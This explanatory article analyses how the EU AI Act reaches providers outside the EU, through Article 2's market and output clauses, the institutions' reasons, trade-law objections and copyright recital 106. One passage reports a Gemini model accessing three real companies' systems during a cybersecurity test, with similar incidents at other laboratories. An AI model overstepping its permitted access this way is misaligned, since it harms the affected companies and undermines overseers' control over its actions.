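# How EU institutions justified applying the AI Act to providers outside the EU

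## Which providers outside the EU does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Regulators elsewhere had mostly responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The legal scholar Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose legally binding rules instead. The Act bans a short list of practices. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or as safety components of certain regulated products. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into many different systems. Many of the companies that provide these systems and models are American or Chinese. The Act covers them when they do certain things on the EU market, wherever their offices are.

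### How the law came about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then each amend the proposal and adopt their own position. Negotiators from both meet the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to agree on a common text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve before it becomes law.

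The EU took a little over four years to develop and adopt the AI Act. The Commission set out its thinking in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed a law in April 2021. The Council agreed its negotiating position, the "general approach", in December 2022. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, and the trilogue produced a political agreement that December. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's official name, records Parliament's position of 13 March 2024 and the Council's decision of 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although most of its duties started later.

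Many of the institutions' reasons appear in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles. Recitals impose no duties, but authorities and courts interpret the articles in light of them. A recital can therefore lead them to choose one plausible reading of an article over another, as the reference page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. It can't override the article, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Nilsson* case in 1998 that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. For example, recital 21 of the AI Act gives a level playing field (the same rules for every seller on the EU market) as one reason for covering foreign providers, but Article 2 would bind those providers in the same way without the recital.

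### The wording of Article 2(1)(a)

Article 2 lists everyone the Act covers. Most of the foreign firms fall under point (a) of its first paragraph, where nearly every term has its own definition. Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the EU, and providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market there, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" in the EU or in a third country (any country outside the EU). The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints the wording next to the relevant recitals.

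The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A company that sells software in the EU under its own brand is therefore a provider even if it commissioned the software from a contractor. Developing a system does not make a company a provider if it neither supplies the system to anyone nor uses it in the EU itself.

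"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The term comes from EU product law, where it originally applied to physical goods. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply it to models offered through a public repository download, a cloud service, a phone app or a chatbot on a website.

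Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally can also count as being on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission's reading draws support from recital 97, which exempts internal processes that lack those features and so implies that the Act covers the others. It is doubtful that a recital is enough to justify this reading. The guidelines don't bind providers, and the Commission accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

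The other trigger, putting into service, applies only to systems. A provider puts a system into service by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or by using its own system in the EU, for the system's intended purpose. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity. Without this trigger, the Act might not cover software built for a single hospital, because the software was never placed on a market.

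As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. A chess program trained with ten times as much would still not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Point (a) does not depend on the owner's nationality, where the servers are or where the model was trained. It therefore covers a Brazilian laboratory that sells a model in Paris, but would not cover a French laboratory that trained a model in Paris, sold it only in Brazil and never used it at home.

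### Four firms

Take a US company that sells recruitment software to employers in France. The software filters applications and scores candidates, which puts it on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company supplies it on the EU market under its own brand, so point (a) applies. It will need:

- a risk-management process, controls on training data, technical documentation and automatic logs;
- a design that lets people oversee the system, and a quality management system for the company itself;
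- a conformity assessment, a CE mark, an entry in an EU database and an authorised representative in the EU.

None of this applies before 2 December 2027. The French employers, as deployers, will have lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the software and telling candidates about it.

A US laboratory that lets EU customers' software send requests to its general-purpose model over an API falls under the part of point (a) on models, even if the model stays on a server in Oregon. The duties for providers of such models already apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, a public summary of the training content and, for non-EU providers, a representative. An open-source licence can exempt the laboratory from some of these duties, including appointing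 a representative. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The laboratory must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever the licence. If the laboratory also offers its own chatbot in the EU, it is the provider of an AI system too and must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

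The AI Act usually doesn't cover a firm with no EU customers. A Canadian company that sells scheduling software to Canadian hospitals, for use in Canada, does nothing that Article 2 covers. But a firm can be covered if its customer sells a product in the EU. Suppose a Canadian laboratory licenses a general-purpose model to an app maker in Toronto, which later sells its app in Germany. The European Commission's view is that the model reaches the EU market along with the app, and that the laboratory is the model's provider even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe. A licence that doesn't mention Europe doesn't change this, but if the laboratory excludes EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", the app maker becomes the model's provider instead.

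The remaining case is a non-EU firm that keeps its system at home and sends only the results to the EU. Suppose a Spanish retailer hires a contractor in India to screen job applicants, and the contractor runs ranking software in Bangalore and emails back a shortlist. Point (a) doesn't apply because nobody has placed the software on the EU market or put it into service there. But Article 2(1)(c), the output clause, covers third-country providers and deployers when someone uses their system's output in the EU. The contractor is a deployer, and from December 2027 it will have to follow the software maker's instructions, keep logs and have people oversee the ranking.

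The output clause is awkwardly drafted for cases where the contractor wrote the software itself. The clause refers to providers, but the Act defines a provider as someone who places a product on the EU market or puts a system into service in the EU. Under a literal reading, a firm that builds a system and uses it only in India is a deployer, not a provider. A court would probably look for a reading that gives the word "provider" some effect in this clause, but no ruling has settled the point.

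### Extraterritorial law or a condition of market access?

Lawyers disagree about whether to call this extraterritorial, mostly because they focus on different aspects of it. Those who call it extraterritorial look at where the firm has to change its behaviour. The recruitment company must reorganise its data handling and quality control in the United States, and the laboratory needs a policy on EU copyright law for training that took place in Oregon. A fine under the rules for AI models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, most of which may come from outside Europe.

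Those who deny that the AI Act is extraterritorial focus on what triggers its duties. A factory in Shenzhen that makes toys for the EU market has to follow EU toy-safety rules in its production there, but few people call those rules extraterritorial, and the factory can avoid them by selling elsewhere. In *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014), Joanne Scott, a professor of European law, reserves "extraterritorial" for laws that bind people with no relevant territorial connection to the regulator. She proposes a middle term, "territorial extension", for cases where a connection exists but the regulator also takes account of conduct abroad.

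For point (a), market access seems the more accurate label, because a provider comes under the Act by supplying something in the EU. The label fits the output clause less well, since the contractor in Bangalore has a client in Europe but no product there. In either case, physical enforcement is limited to the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets inspectors from the AI Office enter business premises, but only in the EU. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them.

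The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers foreign firms on a different basis from the AI Act. Its Article 3(2) applies to a company outside the EU that processes personal data in order to offer goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitor their behaviour there. The first condition requires targeting. Prices in euros or the option to order in a European language point towards it, but it isn't enough that Europeans can open the website. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, on its face, requires only supply on the EU market. Targeting probably still matters to some extent, because EU market surveillance law treats an online offer as making a product available in the EU when the seller aims it at users there, and the Commission wants its own examples read in line with general product law.

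### What applies in December 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. With technical standards and national authorities running late, the legislators postponed those rules. They did not change Article 2(1) or the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". Their changes to Article 2 concern products under sectoral safety laws, the relationship with data protection law, and a new power for the Commission to switch off requirements that duplicate other EU product rules.

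| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to support staff's AI literacy (softened in 2026) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
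| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it, it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The US recruitment company therefore has a reason to launch its system before the rules start to apply.

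The duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year it could designate a model as posing systemic risk, but it couldn't fine anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

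Incidents at AI laboratories have since raised questions about the market trigger. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. By October, Euronews had also covered the issue in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

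Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a product reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is still covered, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data on it, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. However, a laboratory must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, or once it becomes clear that it will. When the duties began, the Commission expected these notices even for models still in training, if the laboratory meant to place them on the EU market. In the Commission's view, that intention is therefore enough to trigger at least one duty, but it is absent when a US laboratory builds a model purely for its own research.

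## Why did the Commission say foreign providers had to be covered?

The Commission argued that exempting foreign providers would make the law fail and would be unfair to their European competitors. It also wanted EU rules to influence other countries' rules, although it never quite gave this as a reason for covering foreign providers.

### Effectiveness

The European Commission first explained this in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It said it was "paramount" that the future law's requirements apply to every relevant business providing AI products or services in the EU, wherever it is based, because otherwise the law's objectives "could not fully be achieved". The Commission gave no examples or figures in that section.

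The Commission wanted to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, make them confident enough to use AI, and give companies legal certainty. A biased hiring program does a job applicant the same harm whether its developer works in Lyon or in Texas, so a law that exempted the Texan developer would leave the applicant unprotected. A law covering only European firms would probably also have missed much of the AI used in the EU. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the Commission put AI investment in 2016 at about €3.2 billion in Europe, €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and it conceded that Europe was weak in consumer applications and online platforms.

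This argument makes no claim about competition. It would justify covering foreign providers even if the EU had no AI industry of its own.

The Commission applied the same principle to conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale, which every provider would have to go through. Foreign firms could use testing bodies in the EU or, if their government had a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, approved bodies at home. The Commission also suggested, though the Act does not require it, that a provider whose system failed because of its training data could fix the problem by "re-training the system in the EU". This would have been harder on foreign providers, since those with servers elsewhere would have had to find computing power in Europe.

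### Several meanings of "level playing field"

The Commission introduced the fairness argument in recital 10 of its April 2021 proposal. This is now recital 21 of the Act, with "deployers" in place of "users". *Recital 21 Application to providers and deployers*, on ai-act-law.eu, says the rules should apply to providers of AI systems "in a non-discriminatory manner", whether they are established in the EU or in a third country, to ensure a level playing field and effective protection of individuals' rights and freedoms across the EU. The recital doesn't mention general-purpose models. The fairness argument for those models appears in recital 106, which is about copyright.

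The Commission also used the phrase "level playing field" to argue that the EU should legislate instead of the member states. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the proposal, it said a single European framework would ensure a level playing field and avoid a patchwork of national rules. This argument is mainly about competition between firms in different member states, such as one under German rules and one under Spanish rules. The memorandum also uses the phrase for public and private operators. The Commission's case for binding providers outside the EU, such as a company in California, is in recital 10.

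The European Commission listed four specific objectives for the law: safe systems that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement, and a single market without national fragmentation. Competition from abroad was not among them either. The Commission based the proposal mainly on a treaty article, Article 114, that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market.

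### The economic case

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study of the policy options and their costs, gives the reasoning that recital 10 lacks. The EU accounts for about a fifth of the world AI market, which makes it attractive to foreign suppliers. European companies more often buy AI or hire contractors to build it than develop it themselves. Foreign suppliers can therefore win customers fairly easily.

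Commission staff therefore concluded that the law gave companies no reason to move investment out of the EU to serve the EU market. A company that moved to Boston would have to meet the same requirements when it sold in Germany. A European company would not have to meet them for products it sold only outside the EU.

The figure of a fifth is a rough estimate. The staff assumed that Europe's 22% share of the AI software market in 2019 would stay constant until 2025. The two research firms whose estimates they used for the size of the world market in 2020 disagreed by a factor of three (€48.8 billion and €15.8 billion). The argument can still hold, since the EU market only has to be large enough that foreign suppliers would rather comply than leave.

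The staff also estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of developing an average AI system, which they assumed to be €170,000. If an outside body has to assess the system, its review of the documentation adds another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total added cost to €9,000 to €14,500, or about 5% to 9% of the development cost.

Suppose a firm in Milan and a firm in Boston each develop a system of this kind, and both need the outside assessment:

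| | Cost to the Milan firm | Cost to the Boston firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in the EU, if the law bound only EU firms | €179,000–€184,500 | €170,000 |
| Sale in the EU, under the AI Act | €179,000–€184,500 | €179,000–€184,500 |
| Sale only in Brazil, under the AI Act | €170,000 | €170,000 |

If the law bound only EU firms, the Boston firm could undercut its rival by skipping the checks. The Milan firm could do the same by moving its headquarters to Switzerland, and its customers in Germany would then get an unchecked system. The European Commission noted that developers eventually pass their costs on to users, so the less regulated product would be cheaper for European buyers.

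For most high-risk systems, the discount would be smaller than it appears from the table. The staff expected outside assessment only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and for AI safety components in products that already go through such checks. Even a biometric provider could avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. A provider of recruitment software would assess its own system, so an exemption would save it around 4%. That is a real advantage, but I doubt it would be enough to justify regulating firms worldwide without the argument from effectiveness.

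The saving would be largest for companies that don't already follow standard practice. The staff estimated that only these companies would have to spend a further €10,733 to make a system robust and accurate.

### Equal rules, unequal burdens

A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small seller. Based on the European Commission's figures for average annual added value, a €7,000 compliance bill is 4% of what a small or medium-sized firm produces (€174,000), 10% for a firm with fewer than ten employees (€69,000) and 0.01% for a large firm (€71.6 million). To recover the €7,000, a seller with 10,000 customers has to charge each of them 70 cents, while a seller with ten customers has to charge each of them €700.

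The staff acknowledged most of this. They replied that much of the cost recurs with every new system, which limits how much large firms save through their size, and that unknown firms gain more than famous ones when the public trusts AI. Small firms would also benefit more from one set of rules for the whole EU. Free testing facilities would help, as would regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out products under an authority's supervision. But the staff accepted that this support would not completely offset the costs.

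None of this depends on nationality, so a small Canadian firm would be in the same position as a small Belgian one. But when a very large foreign company competes with a European start-up, identical rules favour the foreign company.

European firms also benefit less from being free to sell outside the EU without complying. A start-up in Ghent will usually look for its first customers nearby, where the Act applies, while an American rival can grow at home and enter the EU once it can afford the legal costs of complying.

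The estimates are of little use for general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, so the staff didn't estimate what such rules would cost. A percentage based on a €170,000 system can't be applied to a model that costs many millions to train and whose provider has different duties.

### Influence abroad

The Commission also wrote in the Explanatory Memorandum that only common action by the EU could protect its digital sovereignty and use its regulatory powers to "shape global rules and standards". This argument, too, comes from the section on why the EU should act instead of its member states, and the Commission did not present it as a reason for covering foreign providers.

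A law that exempted foreign firms would give them no reason to change their products. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad because the EU market is so large. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies also change the products they offer outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. It forecast that both were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and that the effect would probably be stronger than any similar influence from the US or China.

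This hope is in some tension with the economic case. The impact assessment assumes that firms can comply market by market, so a European company selling only in Brazil avoids the cost. The de facto Brussels effect occurs only if firms find this impractical and sell the European version everywhere. If they do, European firms give up selling a cheaper version abroad, but so do their large competitors. If firms instead adapt their products to each market, the EU has less influence, and a European company that sells one compliant product worldwide may face cheaper rivals outside the EU.

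Members of the European Parliament were still calling for the EU to promote the AI Act abroad as a benchmark after the negotiations ended, in a resolution of 20 May 2026 titled *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*. They argued that its approach could become a competitive advantage in markets that value transparency and respect for rights.

### Does the Act discriminate against foreign sellers?

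The Commission said in the Impact Assessment that its criteria for high-risk systems treat all systems alike, whatever their origin. This is true of the text as written. A recruitment program is high-risk because of what it does, and the same requirements apply whether it comes from Munich or from outside the EU. But one duty falls only on non-EU providers, which must appoint a representative in the EU so that authorities have someone to deal with.

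A requirement that applies equally to domestic and imported products can still break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if it is stricter than it needs to be. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) prohibits members from treating imported products less favourably than similar domestic ones, and separately prohibits unnecessary obstacles to trade.

WTO members must notify the TBT Committee of draft product rules that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade. Locks (2023) lists the AI Act among a growing number of notified digital measures, alongside rules on drones and automated vehicles. The EU notified the Act in November 2021. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that the EU gave its objectives as consumer protection and the prevention of deceptive practices, human health or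 safety, quality requirements, and harmonisation.

That list does not include a level playing field. This is unsurprising, since safety and the prevention of deceptive practices are legitimate aims under the TBT Agreement, while a government that told the WTO it was regulating imports to help domestic firms compete would risk a complaint.

China raised concerns in the committee from March 2022. It considered the definition of an AI system too broad and wanted the EU to drop market surveillance authorities' power to see source code. Later it questioned the conformity assessments and the size of the penalties. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the EU replied that its definition was technology-neutral and drew on the OECD's. It said that authorities would need source code to check high-risk systems but would have to give reasons before asking for it, and that the penalties followed the GDPR model.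 China's objections concerned how much the Act demands, and none amounted to a claim that European firms would get better treatment.

China also objected that no provider could guarantee training data "free of errors and complete", as the draft required. *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act* (Ko, 2026) cites the committee's minutes for this objection. The final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible". Ko, a Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity, thinks even this might go further than the TBT Agreement allows.

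Ko sees other possible conflicts in the Act's conformity assessments. Under the TBT Agreement, these must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence in a product. The EU could exceed that limit if it required a new assessment after every minor update. The Act can also give outside assessors access to a system's trained model and its parameters, which companies usually protect as trade secrets. But Ko puts most of the blame on the WTO rules, which governments wrote for physical goods that stay the same after sale. It isn't even clear that the TBT Agreement covers AI supplied through the cloud, which may count as a service.

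Services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) tests the Act against GATS and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) and finds potential conflicts with both. Her analysis concerns the AI systems the Act bans, so it doesn't settle whether the high-risk requirements are compatible with trade law. Even a ban that applies equally to everyone can restrict trade more than a milder rule would.

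### Complaints from Washington

The US government has repeatedly attacked EU digital rules since early 2025 but has seldom named the AI Act. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The EU laws he named were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

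Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties.

In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies through lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It threatened to retaliate against European firms and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU. Recital 21 of the AI Act contains the same principle, and Mistral has to follow the same rules on general-purpose models as OpenAI. The reply is weaker against a complaint about cost, because rules that apply equally can still be expensive for every company.

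In its May 2026 resolution, the European Parliament warned, without naming a country, that "some external interference" could dilute the EU's standards and undermine its ability to ensure a level playing field. It also asked the Commission to seek a level playing field in trade negotiations through enforceable terms against unfair competition and firm limits on other countries' non-tariff barriers. The US government uses a term very similar to "non-tariff barriers" for the EU's digital rules.

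## What did Parliament and the Council change, and what reasons did they give?

Neither Parliament nor the Council tried to exempt foreign providers in the positions they adopted. They disagreed over less central cases: EU firms that sell abroad, contractors that send only results to the EU, and general-purpose models. The negotiators also added a recital on copyright that lawyers still argue about.

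### Parliament's request in 2020

On 20 October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Parliament voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a law on AI ethics, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). Its Legal Affairs Committee had already drafted one in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The draft would have applied wherever any part of an AI technology was "developed, deployed or used in the Union", even if the software or data were elsewhere or had no fixed location. The committee gave cloud computing as an example.

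Both this test and the AI Act's would cover a US company with customers in France. But the committee's law would also have covered a French laboratory that trained a model in Paris and sold it only in Brazil, because developing the model in the EU was enough for the law to apply. The Commission instead chose the market test used in EU product law.

The committee offered little argument for covering foreign developers. It pointed out that software and data often cross the EU's borders, but concluded from this that countries should cooperate. It used the phrase "level playing field" only for differences within the EU. Parliament's research service gave more openly strategic reasons (EPRS, 2020). It argued that the EU had no rival as a global model for AI governance, so acting early could give European industry an advantage and help EU standards spread.

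### What governments wanted

National governments had until 26 October 2021 to send the Council written comments on the first 29 articles of the proposal. In the Council of the EU's *DK comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark supported a level playing field but found it "still unclear how article 2.1.c can be enforced in practice". Article 2(1)(c) is the output clause, which covers the contractor in Bangalore. Denmark also asked why Article 2(1) left out importers, distributors and manufacturers, all of which the final Act lists. Italy did not comment on Article 2(1) in the Council of the EU's *IT comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

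Bulgaria proposed two changes in the Council of the EU's *BG comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The first was to delete "providers" from the output clause because point (a) already covered them. This had some merit, since the word adds little to that clause, but the Council kept the word. The second was to state that the law did not apply to systems developed in the EU if nobody used their output there, so that software exports would be unaffected.

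None of the three governments objected to point (a). The general approach, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), repeated the Commission's recital on the level playing field. In point (a), the Council replaced "established" with "physically present or established". This looks like a minor wording change, and the Council did not list it among the main changes in its cover note. The governments' ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send the text to ministers. The final Act uses "established or located".

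### Banned systems sold abroad

Parliament adopted its position on the proposal in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. It kept the coverage of foreign providers. Brando Benifei led the work in Parliament with Dragoș Tudorache. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026), a discussion paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO, Benifei later warned that diverging rules could create "a new generation of non-tariff barriers" and that duplicate audits could keep small firms out of a market. He wanted governments to make their documentation and audit methods compatible and to find ways of recognising equivalent results, but he did not propose exempting foreign firms.

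The European Parliament's (2023) amendments would also have extended Article 2 to providers that sell prohibited AI systems or put them into service outside the EU, when the provider or distributor is in the EU. Under this change, a company in Milan could not have sold a foreign government software for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Parliament argued that the EU had to be true to its own values, and that practices unacceptable in Europe because they harm fundamental rights were unacceptable elsewhere too.

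This ban would have depended on where the company was located, which is irrelevant under point (a). That made jurisdiction easier to defend, since governments often regulate what their own companies do abroad. But the ban conflicted with the fair competition argument, because the Milan company would have lost a sale that a company in Boston could still make. The foreign government might have got its software anyway, but Parliament's argument doesn't depend on preventing that, because a government can refuse to let its companies take part in something it considers wrong even if others will do it.

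Negotiators dropped the ban during the trilogue, and the recitals of the final Act include no explanation. *Article 2*, in its 2026 wording, has no similar ban. Bulgaria therefore got most of what it wanted on exports, although this isn't explicit in the Act.

The omission mainly benefits companies that sell software. The Act still covers deployers established in the EU, and it prohibits both selling and using banned systems. If the Milan company ran the scoring system from Italy on behalf of the foreign government, it would probably still violate the Act. If it delivered the software and the government ran it, the Act would not apply, but EU export controls might, because they require a licence for some surveillance technology.

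### The output clause

The official reason for the output clause hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. According to recital 22 of the final Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the clause is meant to prevent "circumvention" of the Act and protect people in the EU. The recital's example is an EU company that hires a firm outside the EU for work involving a high-risk AI system. The firm receives data lawfully collected in the EU, runs it through the system and returns the output. Nobody has placed the system on the EU market or used it there.

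This is a good reason to have some rule of this kind. Without one, the Spanish retailer could escape a deployer's duties by sending its job applications to the contractor in Bangalore, and the applicants would still face the same risk of an unfair ranking.

But the clause isn't limited to evasion. It covers the contractor even if the retailer chose it only because it was cheap. Read literally, it also applies when the foreign firm has no client in Europe and doesn't know that its output will end up there. Parliament wanted to narrow it by requiring that the output be "intended to be used" in the EU. The negotiators put those words in the recital but left them out of the article:

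| Text | Output clause in Article 2 | Accompanying recital |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | "used" | "used" |
| Council general approach, 2022 | "used" | "used" |
| Parliament position, 2023 | "intended to be used" | "intended to be used" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "used" | "intended to be used" |

Suppose an insurer in Toronto uses AI to score a customer's health risk for a Canadian policy. The customer later moves to Germany, where a German insurer uses the old score to set a premium. Pricing health insurance is a high-risk use. The Toronto insurer could be covered under the wording of the article because its system's output was used in the EU, but it would not be covered under the recital because it intended the score only for use in Canada.

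A court could use the recital to read "used" narrowly, since circumvention implies some purpose and a Canadian insurer serving Canadian customers isn't evading anything. But Parliament had put "intended" in the article itself, and a court might treat its omission from the final text as deliberate. The narrow reading seems more sensible, though a recital can't override an article, and the legislators left the mismatch between the two in place when they amended the Act in 2026.

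Denmark's question about enforcement is also still hard to answer. An authority in Madrid can't inspect an office in Bangalore. It can more easily put pressure on the Spanish client, but the client may not count as the deployer, since another company runs the software. The clause may work mainly through contracts, if European clients insist that their contractors comply.

The legislators also made an exception for foreign public authorities and international organisations that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement. The Commission and the Council would have exempted them whenever they acted under an international agreement. The final Act also covers less formal cooperation, but the exemption applies only if the third country or organisation provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

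### General-purpose models

In its general approach, the Council added the first separate rules for what it called general-purpose AI "systems". It argued that a single system could serve many purposes, some of them high-risk, and that its developer should share responsibility with the companies that build on it. For example, a firm in Vienna that built recruitment software on another company's language system would have to meet the high-risk requirements but might not know how the underlying system worked. The Council therefore wanted the original developer to cooperate with firms like this one.

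Although this argument has nothing to do with nationality, Article 2(1)(a) would have covered foreign providers of general-purpose AI without any change, because the Council treated general-purpose AI as a kind of AI system. The Council was cautious about what those providers should have to do. The Commission would have had to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment before specifying how some of the high-risk requirements would apply. The assessment would have filled the gap in the 2021 cost estimates.

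ChatGPT came out a few days before ministers approved the Council's text. Smuha links the later addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. Parliament's June 2023 position placed duties directly on providers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. These duties would have applied whether the provider offered the model alone, inside a product, as a service or under an open-source licence. The final Act also placed duties directly on model providers, without waiting for the study the Council had wanted.

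The final version of point (a) mentions general-purpose models separately. The Act treats a model as a component of a system, not as a system itself, so without the addition, a US laboratory that supplied only a model could have argued that point (a) did not cover it.

The output clause, by contrast, still refers only to AI systems. It therefore doesn't impose the duties of model providers on a laboratory that keeps its model off the EU market, even if text written with the model reaches Europe. That text might still bring the provider or deployer of a system built on the model under the Act.

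### Copyright and training outside the EU

The negotiators' clearest argument for binding foreign model providers concerns copyright. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The AI Act treats training AI models as a form of this mining. Copyright owners can opt out, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. The article doesn't mention where training takes place.

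Recital 106, as given on the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, applies the copyright duty to any provider placing a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. Its stated reason is to ensure a level playing field, so that no provider gains an advantage on the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

A laboratory in Lyon might have to leave every newspaper that has opted out from its training data, while a competitor in Oregon copies the same newspapers and relies on the US doctrine of fair use. The Oregon laboratory would have more text to train on and could sell the resulting model in France. The Lyon laboratory could also move its training to Oregon. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) says the recital aims to prevent this kind of "regulatory arbitrage". According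 to the law firm Freshfields, the legislators apparently wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Copyright is territorial, so whether copying is lawful normally depends on the law of the country where it happens. Training an AI model in Oregon therefore ordinarily does not infringe French or German copyright. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, for example, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

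Before the Act was final, the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) set out two readings of the draft recital. It might only require a provider to have a policy, or it might extend EU copyright law to copying abroad. Experts told him that the second reading could conflict with copyright treaties and with the respect that countries owe one another's laws.

Quintais, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, argued in a 2024 post on a Wolters Kluwer blog that the recital "exceeds the legal provision it supports". In his view, it broadens the territorial scope of the duty in Article 53 and, with it, of copyright law itself, which a recital can't do. His *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) discusses whether the Act improperly extends its reach beyond Europe. Scannell's *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the claim of extraterritorial effect is in the recital but not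 in Article 53. Milejska's *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a conflict between the EU's ambition to set global standards and the territorial nature of copyright, and says this conflict leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about the law.

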